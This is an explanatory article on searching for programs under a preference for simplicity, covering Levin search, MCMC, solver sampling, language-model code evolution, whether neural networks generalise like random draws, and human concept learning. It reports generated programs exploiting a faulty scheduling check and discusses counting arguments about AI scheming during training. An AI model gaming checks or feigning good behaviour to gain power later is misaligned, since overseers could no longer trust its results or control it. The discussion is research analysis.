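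A learner might use Levin search only because computing time is limited, while still thinking that the slow program is more likely to be right. A learner using the speed prior instead counts slowness as evidence that a program is wrong. If the data come from the slow program, a learner with the variant needs enough evidence to overcome a 50-bit penalty for that program's running time. Whether the penalty is reasonable depends on how the data arose, so we can't decide it by counting programs.

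### Replacing the coin

For every method so far, the work needed to find a program of l bits includes a factor of about 2ˡ. The learner can avoid this factor only by making the right program more likely to come up. Suppose it draws programs from another distribution Q, called a proposal. The average number of draws needed to find a program that fits the data is then 1 divided by the total probability that Q gives to such programs.

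But each fitting program h is now the first one found with probability proportional to Q(h), so Q has replaced 2⁻ˡ as the prior. To restore the original prior, the learner can keep each fitting program h with probability proportional to 2⁻ˡ/Q(h) and discard the rest. This works well only if Q gives enough probability to the programs that coin flips would be likely to produce. If it doesn't, the learner has to discard nearly all the other fitting programs, and loses much of the speedup.

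A search can use experience from earlier tasks to propose better programs. Schmidhuber later built the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, a version of Levin search that can start from any distribution over programs and reuses code from tasks it has already solved. Each program runs for at most its probability multiplied by the total search time. After practice on simpler tasks involving a small formal language, the solver found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of discs.

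Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state that past data can speed up the search by a factor of at most 2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits of information the data share with the solution. If past problems supply 60 of the 100 bits in a program, the number of draws falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁰, which takes about 18 minutes at a billion draws a second. They also point out that past problems would not help if the data came from the universal prior itself, so experience helps only if real problems share components.

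### Changing a program a little at a time

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, starts with one program and repeatedly proposes a small change to it, such as swapping one instruction for another. If the new program has a higher posterior weight than the old one, the learner accepts the change. If it has a lower weight, the learner accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. (This is the rule when a change and its reverse are equally likely proposals. Otherwise the ratio includes a correction.)

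Under a strict check, every program that fails has a weight of zero, so the weights can't guide the walk from one failing program to a better one. One remedy is to give each program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, divided by 32 for every mismatch with the data. A change that adds three bits and removes one mismatch then multiplies the weight by four, so the learner always accepts it. If the change adds three bits without removing a mismatch, the learner accepts it with probability 1/8.

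The preference for simplicity here comes from the weights, which favour shorter programs. The proposals affect only how fast the walk explores the programs, provided that it can reach every program and runs for long enough. In a short run, the program it ends on may depend more on where it started and which changes were easy to make.

The walk can be very slow if several changes have to happen together. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) proves a limit for every search that learns about programs only from their scores, including MCMC, Levin search and evolutionary methods. The limit depends on the largest number of choices in a program that must all change at once before the score improves. If there are ten such choices, each with 53 alternatives to the starting value, and only one combination works, the search may have to score around 10¹⁷ candidates.

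One of Silva's examples hides a 40-digit binary number in a program. The score is zero if any digit is wrong, so a search guided by the score needs about 5.5 × 10¹¹ tries on average. If the score instead responded to each digit separately, 21 tries would be enough. Anyone who looks at the first number the program prints can work out all 40 digits with a few arithmetic operations per digit. The result is a worst case, and many practical scores do reflect partial progress.

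Silva's own system combines search with methods that infer parts of a program directly from the data. It recovered programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, but many of the sequences were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones. For one chaotic-looking sequence, it found a program of 74.5 bits in the system's code. Drawing that program blindly would take about 850,000 years at a billion draws a second. Inferring structure is much faster, but it misses any program whose structure the method can't represent.

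### Using a solver to find programs that fit

*Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning* (Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, 2016) describes a way to sample programs without running them one at a time. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar for the programs allowed. The system turns the choices in the sketch into unknown bits and the examples into conditions on those bits. A constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions, then finds programs that fit the examples.

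The solver may find programs in any order, so it has no useful preference for short ones. Ellis and colleagues add this preference by giving shorter programs more copies. They first fix all unused bits so that each program appears once. Then they add d extra bits. A program of l bits must set the first l of these to 1, and the rest are free. If d is 30, a 10-bit program has 2²⁰ copies, or about a million, and a 30-bit program has one. This is the same counting argument as for fixed-length programs, except that the researchers add the free bits on purpose.

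Listing all the copies would take too long, so the system first adds random conditions. Each condition specifies whether a randomly chosen set of bits must contain an even or an odd number of 1s, which removes about half of the remaining copies. The system adds conditions until few copies are left, then lists these and picks one at random. This scheme picks programs of more than d bits too often, so the system rejects most of them afterwards.

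Ellis and colleagues tested the sampler on 22 problems, 19 on editing text and three on sorting, reversing or counting lists. The text problems took between 21 and 84 seconds per sample on average, depending on the number of examples. Sorting took up to 26 minutes. For some problems, programs that fit had a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ or less, so even at a million draws a second, guess and check would take more than 35 years. An earlier solver-based method produced no samples for any text problem within an hour.

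One task turns "1/21/2001" into "01". A program could take the last two characters, take everything from the last 0 onwards, or ignore the input and print "01". All three fit this example but can give different answers for other dates. Most samples were the shortest program that fits, so a single sample predicted about as well as that program. The advantage of sampling came from drawing many samples and offering the user several of the most frequent answers, which included the right one more often.

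As in the original argument, short programs are more probable here because they are short, but the person who writes the sketch decides which programs are short. "Take the last two characters", for example, needs few bits because the sketch already includes an instruction for extracting part of a text and allows positions to be counted from the end.

### Language models that write the candidates

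A language model can write programs for another program to test. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, and the open-source ShinkaEvolve both keep a collection of programs, show some of the better ones to a language model and prompt it to improve them. Researchers have used both to search for better solutions to mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii.

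In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the elaborate loop was necessary. They tried two simple methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The first gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The second works in rounds, each time showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. This second method matched AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on seven.

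The full study, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gives slightly different counts. Each method except AlphaEvolve had a budget of $20 per problem:

| Method | Matches or beats ShinkaEvolve | Matches or beats AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Draws in rounds | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | | 3 of 9 |
| AlphaEvolve | 7 of 9 | |

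ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger. One problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, the simple methods 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Independent draws also did poorly in machine learning competitions, matching or beating a specialised system in only two of ten.

These random draws are far from blind, because the model has learned from a huge amount of human code and the prompt adds more information. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve a prompt with expert hints about packing circles, it reached the best known result in all three runs, compared with one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions,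 every method reached 0.3482.

Few researchers have made this comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that use such loops to improve recommendation and ranking software. The developers had not compared any of these systems with random search on an equal budget.

Later results suggest that the answer depends on the task and the budget. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, with 64 proposals per run. Independent draws improved little after the first few, while three versions of an evolutionary loop kept improving. Independent draws all come from the same distribution, so they help only if it gives good programs a reasonable chance. A few thousand draws are enough if that chance is one in a thousand, but if it is 2⁻⁶⁰, the learner needs to change the distribution,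 for example by showing the model its earlier attempts.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with up to 40 independent runs of 200 steps each. On a task about planning data transfers, the method that came last with one run came first with 40. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with four long runs and another with 36 short ones. Rankings are commonly based on a single run, so they may pick the wrong method.

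More runs also produced programs that exploited a faulty check. In one task, each program had to schedule 100 transactions, but the check didn't confirm that the schedule included all of them. One program scored over four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling a single transaction. Guess and check guarantees only that the programs it keeps pass the check. If a program that exploits the check is also shorter than one that does the whole task, a preference for short programs makes the problem worse.

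In these comparisons, the learner keeps the program with the highest score regardless of length, so any preference for simplicity must come from the language model. The model builds a program piece by piece, and the program's probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities. Each extra piece lowers the product, but some lower it much more than others. A long routine that appears in thousands of textbooks can therefore be more probable than a short line that nobody would write.

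One can still describe this as a preference for short programs, in a language where a program h is −log₂ Q(h) bits long and familiar programs are therefore short. The Occam bound also applies to these lengths, because it holds for any distribution that the learner fixes in advance. If a model gives a program a probability of 2⁻²⁰, the learner needs about a million draws to find it and about 340 examples to guarantee an error of at most 5%, even if the program would take thousands of bits to write on a universal machine.

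The guarantee fails if the model was trained on the test data. It also doesn't apply directly when a loop puts the scores of earlier programs into the prompt, because the data then influence which programs the model generates next.

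## Whether trained neural networks behave like random draws that fit the data

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, passes through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The last layer gives the answer, such as a label for the picture.

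The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function from inputs to answers that the network computes with those weights. We can treat the weights as the bits of a program, and the network's architecture, meaning its arrangement of neurons, as the machine that reads them. Some weights are free to take any value without changing the function, like the bits after a program's end marker. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the answer. A function that needs only a few neurons leaves more weights free, so more settings compute it.

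People usually train networks by gradient descent rather than by guess and check. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes all of them slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. The most common version, stochastic gradient descent, computes each change from a small batch of examples instead of the whole set.

Modern networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. Many settings of these weights fit perfectly, and some of them do badly on new data, yet gradient descent usually finds settings that do well. According to the volume hypothesis, this happens because settings that predict new data well fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data. If so, drawing weights at random until some fit would predict about as well as gradient descent, only more slowly. The rival explanation is that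 only a small minority of the settings that fit also predict well, and gradient descent is biased towards them.

### A small network inside a large one

Buzaglo and colleagues proved a theorem based on the idea of free weights. They suppose that a small network, the teacher, produces the correct labels, and that the learner draws random weights for a larger network, the student, until the student fits the data. Each weight is equally likely to take any of a fixed number of values, including zero.

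Suppose both networks take 100 inputs and each weight has 16 possible values. The teacher has one layer of 10 neurons between input and answer, and the student has 1,000. The student computes the teacher's function if 10 of its neurons copy the teacher's and the other 990 have an outgoing weight of zero. This fixes 1,000 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones, and leaves the other 99,000 free. A random student therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least 16⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰.

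With this probability, the bound for random survivors requires about 111,000 examples for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. A bound that treated every setting of the student's 101,000 weights as a separate candidate would require about 5.6 million. A larger student needs more examples, because each extra neuron adds one more weight that has to be zero. With 2,000 neurons, it would need about 167,000.

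Extra width reduces the chance of matching the teacher more in a network with several layers, because each neuron that copies a teacher neuron must also give zero weight to every unused neuron in the layer below. Between two student layers of 1,000 neurons, with ten teacher neurons in each, about 10,000 weights must take particular values. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the number drops to about 2,100 if each neuron also has a single multiplier for its total input. Setting that multiplier to zero turns the neuron off, so its incoming weights can take any value. A small change to the architecture can therefore greatly change how probable simple functions are, while leaving the set of possible functions much the same.

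The theorem is useful only if a small teacher exists. No network labels real image collections perfectly, so nobody knows how large a perfect teacher would have to be. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the error rate of ResNet50, a standard network that mislabels 25% of new photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Their bound would match that error if a network one-twentieth as wide as ResNet50, with about 159,000 weights, could produce the labels, but they can't check whether such a network exists.

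They also prove that the share of fitting settings with a high error shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. But a learner that doesn't draw settings in proportion to their volume could end up in this small share, or avoid it better than random draws do. The theorem describes guess and check, so experiments are needed to compare it with gradient descent.

### Do random and trained networks find the same functions?

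In a 2019 paper, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied untrained networks with random weights. They found that the probability of a network computing a given function varied by orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially as the function became more complex. This pattern is consistent with the weaker coding theorem but doesn't follow from it.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether this preference persists after training. In one experiment, they trained a network a million times, from different random weights, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Every run used the same 10,000 pictures and stopped once the network labelled them all correctly. They then recorded how the network labelled 100 new pictures, counting each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of labels as a different function.

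Guess and check is infeasible on 10,000 pictures, so the researchers estimated what it would find using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that behaves exactly like a network with random weights and infinitely wide layers. They conditioned the model on the training labels, drew a million samples, and compared the resulting functions with those from gradient descent.

The two methods mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and the probabilities the two methods gave each of these functions usually differed by less than a factor of ten. By comparison, the average probability of a function is about 10⁻³⁰. Gradient descent mislabelled 1.88% of the new pictures on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%. Since only about one function in 10²⁵ makes three or fewer mistakes on the 100 pictures, both methods must strongly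 favour accurate functions. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for pictures of clothing and for film reviews, and concluded that most of the bias is in the parameter-function map before training starts.

The agreement is impressive, but part of it may have a simpler cause. Mingard and colleagues also found that some pictures were much harder than others, and that mistakes on different pictures were roughly independent. Two accurate learners that tend to misclassify the same badly written digits will give similar probabilities to the same functions, even if they work differently. The comparison also relies on an infinitely wide model, which may not describe the networks people actually train, so a direct test has to randomly sample real networks.

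### Guess and check on real networks

Chiang and colleagues, who named the volume hypothesis, tested it by drawing networks with random weights, keeping those that labelled every training picture correctly, and comparing them with networks trained by gradient descent. They used very small training sets because a function that guesses at random fits n two-way labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so fitting even 32 examples takes about four billion draws. Among networks with similar training loss, after an adjustment for the size of the weights, the randomly drawn networks did about as well on new pictures as the trained ones.

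Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights used for gradient descent. Their main example used 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7, with 2,000 networks from each method. When they drew the starting weights evenly from −1 to 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, gradient descent labelled 83.6% of new pictures correctly and guess and check 82.8%. With the usual smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

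In these networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number multiplies the final outputs by the same number but doesn't change the label. The size of the weights therefore doesn't affect guess and check, but it strongly affects gradient descent, which changes the weights in proportion to how fast the loss is falling. The loss measures errors on a continuous scale and is close to zero when the network gives the right labels with very large outputs. If the weights start large, training almost stops as soon as the labels are right, even if a small change to one of the pictures would flip its label. If they start small, training continues and moves the boundary between the classes further from the training pictures.

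Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks already found by guess and check. These networks fitted every training picture, but further training improved nearly all of them on new pictures. With so few training examples, the best functions therefore take up only a small part of the parameter volume that fits the data.

Peleg and Hein then varied the networks' width and depth. Wider networks did better with gradient descent but not with guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and did no better or worse with gradient descent, which suggests that the architecture explains the effect of depth. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, because deep networks often do well when there is plenty of data.

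This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for training sets of up to 32 pictures. But 32 two-way labels supply at most 32 bits, and the bound for random survivors requires far more examples even for a target with a 100-bit program. With only 16 or 32 examples, we should expect many functions that predict badly to pass the check. What happens with larger training sets matters more, but nobody can run guess and check on those directly.

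### Width and depth in a problem that mathematicians can solve

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) answers part of this question for matrix factorization, a simplified kind of neural network. The learner has to reconstruct a table of numbers from measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many tables fit the measurements.

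The task is possible because the hidden table has a simple structure. In the simplest case, the table has rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is 2, 4 and the second row starts with 3, its second entry must be 6. A rank-one table with five rows and five columns has 25 entries, but only nine numbers are free to vary.

The learner builds its table by multiplying several tables of weights together. The depth is the number of these tables, and the width is their inner size. Guess and check keeps drawing all the weights at random until the product matches the measurements to within a fixed tolerance.

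Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the width grows. With two tables, each entry of the product is a sum of as many terms as the width. With many terms, the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. If each measurement reveals one entry, a learner that matches the revealed entries therefore does no better on the others than if it had drawn a single table and ignored the measurements. A learner that draws outputs directly instead of programs fails in the same way.

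Gradient descent can still succeed on this problem. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that, at depth two, gradient descent starting from small random weights recovers a hidden low-rank table almost exactly if the measurements are suitable. The probability of success approaches 100% as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

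Increasing depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying by a random table stretches some directions more than others, and after many multiplications one direction dominates, so the product is close to rank one. If the hidden table also has rank one, nearly all the products that match suitable measurements are close to the hidden table. The chance that guess and check fails shrinks in proportion to one over the depth.

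Fink's layered machines similarly lose information as they get deeper, and they also end up favouring simple functions. However, the hidden table in the depth theorem is exactly the kind that deep products favour. The same preference would make a table with unrelated rows harder to recover.

Alexander and colleagues checked both results with 15 measurements of five-by-five tables. Guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, up to a depth of ten, while gradient descent did well throughout in the cases their theorems cover. The width theorem requires the function inside each neuron to treat positive and negative totals symmetrically, which rules out the functions in many practical networks. It also keeps the tolerance fixed as the width grows, so guess and check might still do well if the tolerance shrank with width. The depth theorem applies only to networks that multiply and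 add, with weights rescaled so that their product keeps a constant size.

The width result is compatible with that of Mingard and colleagues, whose random networks were infinitely wide and still predicted well, because the inputs differ. In matrix factorization, each column of the table is the network's answer to an input with a single 1 in it, and no two of these inputs overlap. Two pictures of a 7 usually share many dark pixels, so even an infinitely wide network gives related answers to them, and a label for one carries information about the other.

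### Counting the networks that fit

A method from physics can estimate volumes of parameter space without waiting for a random draw to fit the data. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied it to a small network trained to separate points arranged in spirals. In most of the volume where the network fitted the training points perfectly, it also classified new points very accurately, and this accuracy rose with depth.

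*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to larger training sets, using techniques developed for simulating molecules. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that in many of these tests, most networks with a low training loss, measured by volume in parameter space, predicted new data at least as well as networks trained by carefully tuned gradient descent. In one test, the advantage disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

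These results seemed to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the two groups had used very different amounts of data, and studied the range in between. They gave every weight one of two values, −1 or 1, so that they could count settings instead of measuring a continuous volume. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights. Its task was to sort small pictures, either of handwritten digits or of clothing, into ten classes using 30, 300 or 600 labelled examples.

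The method, called the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through the weight settings:

1. Start with the same estimated count for every combination of training accuracy and test accuracy.
2. Propose changing a few weights, and find the accuracies that result.
3. Accept the change if the new combination has a lower estimate than the old one. If it has a higher estimate, accept with probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one.
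4. Raise the estimate for the combination where the walk now is, and go back to step 2.

Common combinations soon get high estimates, which push the walk towards rare ones. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The researchers gradually shrink the increases in step 4 to make the estimates more accurate. They can then find the test accuracy shared by most of the settings that label every training picture correctly. A random draw from those settings would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to this value.

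The table gives this accuracy first, followed by that of networks trained with gradient descent on all the examples at once, in percent:

| Pictures and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, basic | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| Digits, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
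| Clothing, basic | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Clothing, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Clothing, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

Gradient descent leads by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples and by 5 to 14 with 600. But for the deeper network on digits, the lead grows from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600. The lead of stochastic gradient descent also falls overall, from 17–27 points to 7–12.

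Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent supplies most of the useful bias when data are scarce, and that the architecture becomes more important as the data grow. They also found that, with more examples, the test accuracies of the parameter settings that fit the training data become concentrated in a narrower range, so it matters less which of these settings a learner draws.

The conclusion is less clear if we compare the ratio of errors instead of the gap in percentage points. On digits, the basic network makes 1.7 times as many errors with random draws as with gradient descent after 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many after 600. The ratio is higher at 600 examples than at 30 for all three networks on digits, but lower for all three on clothing. The gap in percentage points has to shrink eventually if both methods keep improving, so it can shrink even while gradient descent avoids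 a growing share of the errors that random draws make.

The largest training set has only 600 pictures, a hundredth of the standard collection of digits, and some of the walks took more than 600 hours. The networks' two-valued weights are also unusual. The results explain how both earlier findings could be right, but they don't establish how closely random draws match gradient descent on a full-sized problem.

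### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a network already trained by gradient descent and estimate the probability that random starting weights would land in the surrounding region where the network behaves almost the same. They call this probability the local volume. To estimate it, they move away from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's behaviour has changed by more than a small amount, record the distance, and repeat this in many directions. Most of the volume may lie along a few long, narrow directions that a random choice would miss, so they use information from training to try those directions more often.

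For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate this probability as one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per weight. Storing each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number would take fewer bits, so the figure can't be close to the length of the model's shortest description. The method tends to underestimate volume, and it counts only the region around one setting, although distant settings may compute the same function. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

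Comparisons between networks may still be informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two networks on the same photographs, but rewarded one of them for doing badly on a separate set. This "poisoned" network learned its training photographs but did worse on new ones, and it ended up with a smaller local volume than the normal network. Its volume had been larger for much of the training, until about the time it began to overfit.

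This result fits the volume hypothesis, which predicts that settings that generalise badly are rarer. It doesn't show that gradient descent reaches settings in proportion to their volume, because the researchers deliberately pushed the poisoned network towards one that generalises badly. Scherlis and Belrose themselves think training probably doesn't draw exact samples from the posterior. When the loss is shaped like a bowl, for example, gradient descent quickly narrows the spread of the weights in steep directions but hardly changes it in shallow ones, so the resulting spread doesn't match the posterior. They find it more plausible that training reaches each separate region of low loss with a probability proportional to its volume, however the weights are distributed within it.

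### How far the analogy with programs goes

A uniform prior over a fixed number of weights resembles the uniform prior over programs under a length cap, and both favour functions that leave many of the weights or program bits unused. But a network of fixed size carries out the same limited number of steps on every input, so it isn't a universal machine and can't run a program that loops until it has an answer. Some functions with short programs may need many weights to be set exactly, which would make them rare among randomly drawn networks, as the odd-number rule is in Fink's layered machines.

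The architecture therefore plays much the same role for networks as the choice of language does for programs. Mingard and colleagues showed this by adding a step called max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a picture, to a network that classified clothing. The best function they found became more probable, both in the random model and after training, and the average error after training fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. People design such steps using what they know about pictures, which makes useful functions easier to express. Pakman and colleagues go further and argue that the volume hypothesis can't be a basic explanation at all. Whether a setting predicts well depends on the new data as well as on the network, so a large volume of good settings only shows that the network's built-in bias matches the task.

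The distribution of the weights also matters. When the weights are drawn from a much wider range, most random networks are complex. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary of the 2025 journal version of the study by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, this weakens the preference for simple functions and worsens predictions on new data. That supports the idea that the prior shapes what networks learn, but it isn't a clean test, because changing the range of the weights also changes where gradient descent starts.

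Peleg and Hein's experiment better separates the effect of volume from that of the training path. They started training from smaller weights, which left the volume of each function almost unchanged because the size of the weights doesn't affect which label the network predicts. The accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent still rose from 83.6% to 96.3%. Volume can't explain this rise, so the path of training must matter.

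The order of the training examples can affect which function stochastic gradient descent finds, because each step starts from where the previous batch left the parameters. Order makes no difference to guess and check, since parameters that fit the examples in one order fit them in any other. Mingard and colleagues found that changing the batch size also shifted the probabilities of finding particular functions, although changing the step size could offset this. These effects were small compared with the enormous range of probabilities in their experiments.

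Scherlis and Belrose suggest that popular training methods such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, might generalise worse in some cases because they partly cancel the advantage of functions with large volumes. If so, a method that reduced the loss as efficiently as possible could make worse predictions on new data than a slower one.

The online essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* takes the comparison with programs more literally, proposing that training a network amounts to a search for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. For example, small networks can learn to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. Researchers examined these networks' weights and found that some of the networks represent the numbers as rotations and combine the rotations, instead of storing a table of answers.

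If networks do learn algorithms like this, the volume hypothesis doesn't explain how they find them. Drawing weights at random would take an impractically large number of attempts to produce even a small language model, while gradient descent succeeds because most of its steps bring some improvement. This restricts it to algorithms that it can build up gradually. A simple algorithm that works only when all its parts are in place could have a large volume and still be very hard for training to find, like the 40-digit number that could be found only by guessing every digit at once. Gradient descent may therefore favour simple functions, as random draws do, but still learn different ones.

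### Counting the goals that a trained AI might have

Some writers on AI safety have used counting to predict what goals an AI would acquire in training. Joe Carlsmith discussed such an argument in a 2023 report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. The argument is that many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme and only a few are the ones its trainers intended, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Among the functions that fit the training data, those that fail on new data vastly outnumber those that succeed, but trained networks usually succeed.

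The objection works against treating all functions, or all goals, as equally likely. It doesn't work against counting weight settings or programs, because that count already gives simple functions more of the total and can predict successful generalisation. Counting weight settings or programs is the same argument as preferring simplicity, so neither independently supports the other. Applying the argument to goals requires knowing how much of the volume of weight settings that fit the training data belongs to schemers and how much to AIs with the intended goals. A long list of possible goals doesn't settle this, because the intended goals might be simple enough to take up more of that volume than all the others together, or they might take up less. The experiments on digits and clothing don't measure these shares either, and they leave open how closely gradient descent follows volume.

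## Whether people learn by sampling hypotheses

People can often learn a new category from a few examples, although many rules would fit those examples. Some cognitive scientists propose that people store a concept as a short expression in a mental language, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the language of thought. Learning a concept then means finding an expression that fits the examples. Some psychologists add that people do this by sampling, so each learner picks at random from the expressions that fit and is more likely to pick a simple one.

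### A grammar that writes rules

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, describe a grammar that could supply the expressions. Suppose that objects differ in colour, shape, size and pattern, with two possible values for each. The grammar builds a rule through random choices:

1. Decide whether to add an alternative or finish the rule.
2. Within each alternative, decide whether to add a condition or finish the alternative.
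3. For each condition, pick one of the four features and then one of its two values.

The word "or" joins the alternatives, and "and" joins the conditions within each alternative. If we make every choice by flipping a fair coin, picking a feature takes two flips and every other choice takes one.

| Rule | Coin flips | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 1/128 |
| Red and small | 11 | 1/2,048 |
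| (Red and small) or (round and plain) | 21 | 1/2,097,152 |

Each extra condition in an alternative takes four more flips, which makes the expression 16 times less likely. The flips also determine where the expression ends, so the expressions are self-delimiting programs in a very limited language.

There is no psychological reason to assume that the choices are fair, so Goodman and colleagues treat all possible settings of their probabilities as equally likely and average over them. The first rule in the table then has a probability of 1/288, and the last about one in 17 million. (The paper gives about half this value for the first rule, but the factors it lists multiply to 1/288.) Averaging also favours rules that reuse a feature. For example, "(red and small) or (red and plain)" becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the last rule in the table, although both take 21 flips.

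People sometimes keep a rule that gets an example wrong, so in the model each mismatch divides a rule's weight by a fixed factor instead of eliminating the rule. Goodman and colleagues illustrate this with nine labelled objects from a 1978 experiment by Medin and Schaffer. "Red" gets two of the nine wrong, and the 21-flip rule gets them all right. If each mismatch divides the weight by about 2.7, "red" and "small" have the highest posterior probability, at 23% each. If it divides the weight by about 400, the 21-flip rule has the highest, at 5.9%, and "red" has 2.7%. In the model, showing the same examples again has the same effect as increasing this factor, so practice should move people from simple rules with exceptions to longer rules without them.

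### Are simpler rules easier to learn?

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) measured the complexity of a rule by counting the feature values in its shortest expression using "and", "or" and "not". "Red" has a complexity of 1. "(Red and small) or (blue and large)" has a complexity of 4, because no shorter expression picks out the same objects.

Feldman showed 215 people drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four features, such as the number and shape of their nuclei. People first had 10 to 20 seconds to study a screen showing every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members of an invented species. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and said which were members. The experiments covered 41 types of rule for membership.

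Accuracy fell as complexity rose. For the six types of rule that pick out four of the eight objects with three features, the complexities are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. This matches the order of difficulty that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found in 1961. People also did better when fewer objects fit the rule than didn't, although this doesn't affect the rule's complexity. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy. Feldman attributed the rest to unknown strategies and limits on how people process the examples.

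Psychologists have long known that people learn "red and small" more easily than "red or small", and many took this as a basic preference for "and". The effect of group size may explain the difference instead. The two rules are equally complex, but with two yes-or-no features, "red and small" picks out one object in four and "red or small" picks out three.

These complexities depend on the language, as program lengths do. The hardest of the six types picks out objects that have an even number of three given properties. It would need only three feature values instead of ten if the language had a single word for "one or the other but not both". People's difficulty with this rule suggests that their mental language has no such word. Nobody has found a correct language for an ideal learner, but experiments can provide evidence about the language people use.

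Feldman's experiment shows that people remember a classification better when it has a short description. It doesn't show how people choose between rules that fit, because the screen showed every object's label and so left only one possible classification. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* suggests more broadly that people infer the simplest category consistent with the examples. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) explain learning by minimum description length, a method that selects the hypothesis giving the shortest total description of itself and the data. They tested this on regular and irregular categories and found that it accounted well for people's performance. Neither proposal requires the learner to draw anything at random.

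### What group averages hide

Medin and Schaffer's nine examples leave seven of the sixteen possible objects unlabelled, so people have to generalise. Goodman and colleagues predict how people will classify a new object by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that put it in the category. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reports that these predictions almost perfectly match the proportions of people who put the objects in the category.

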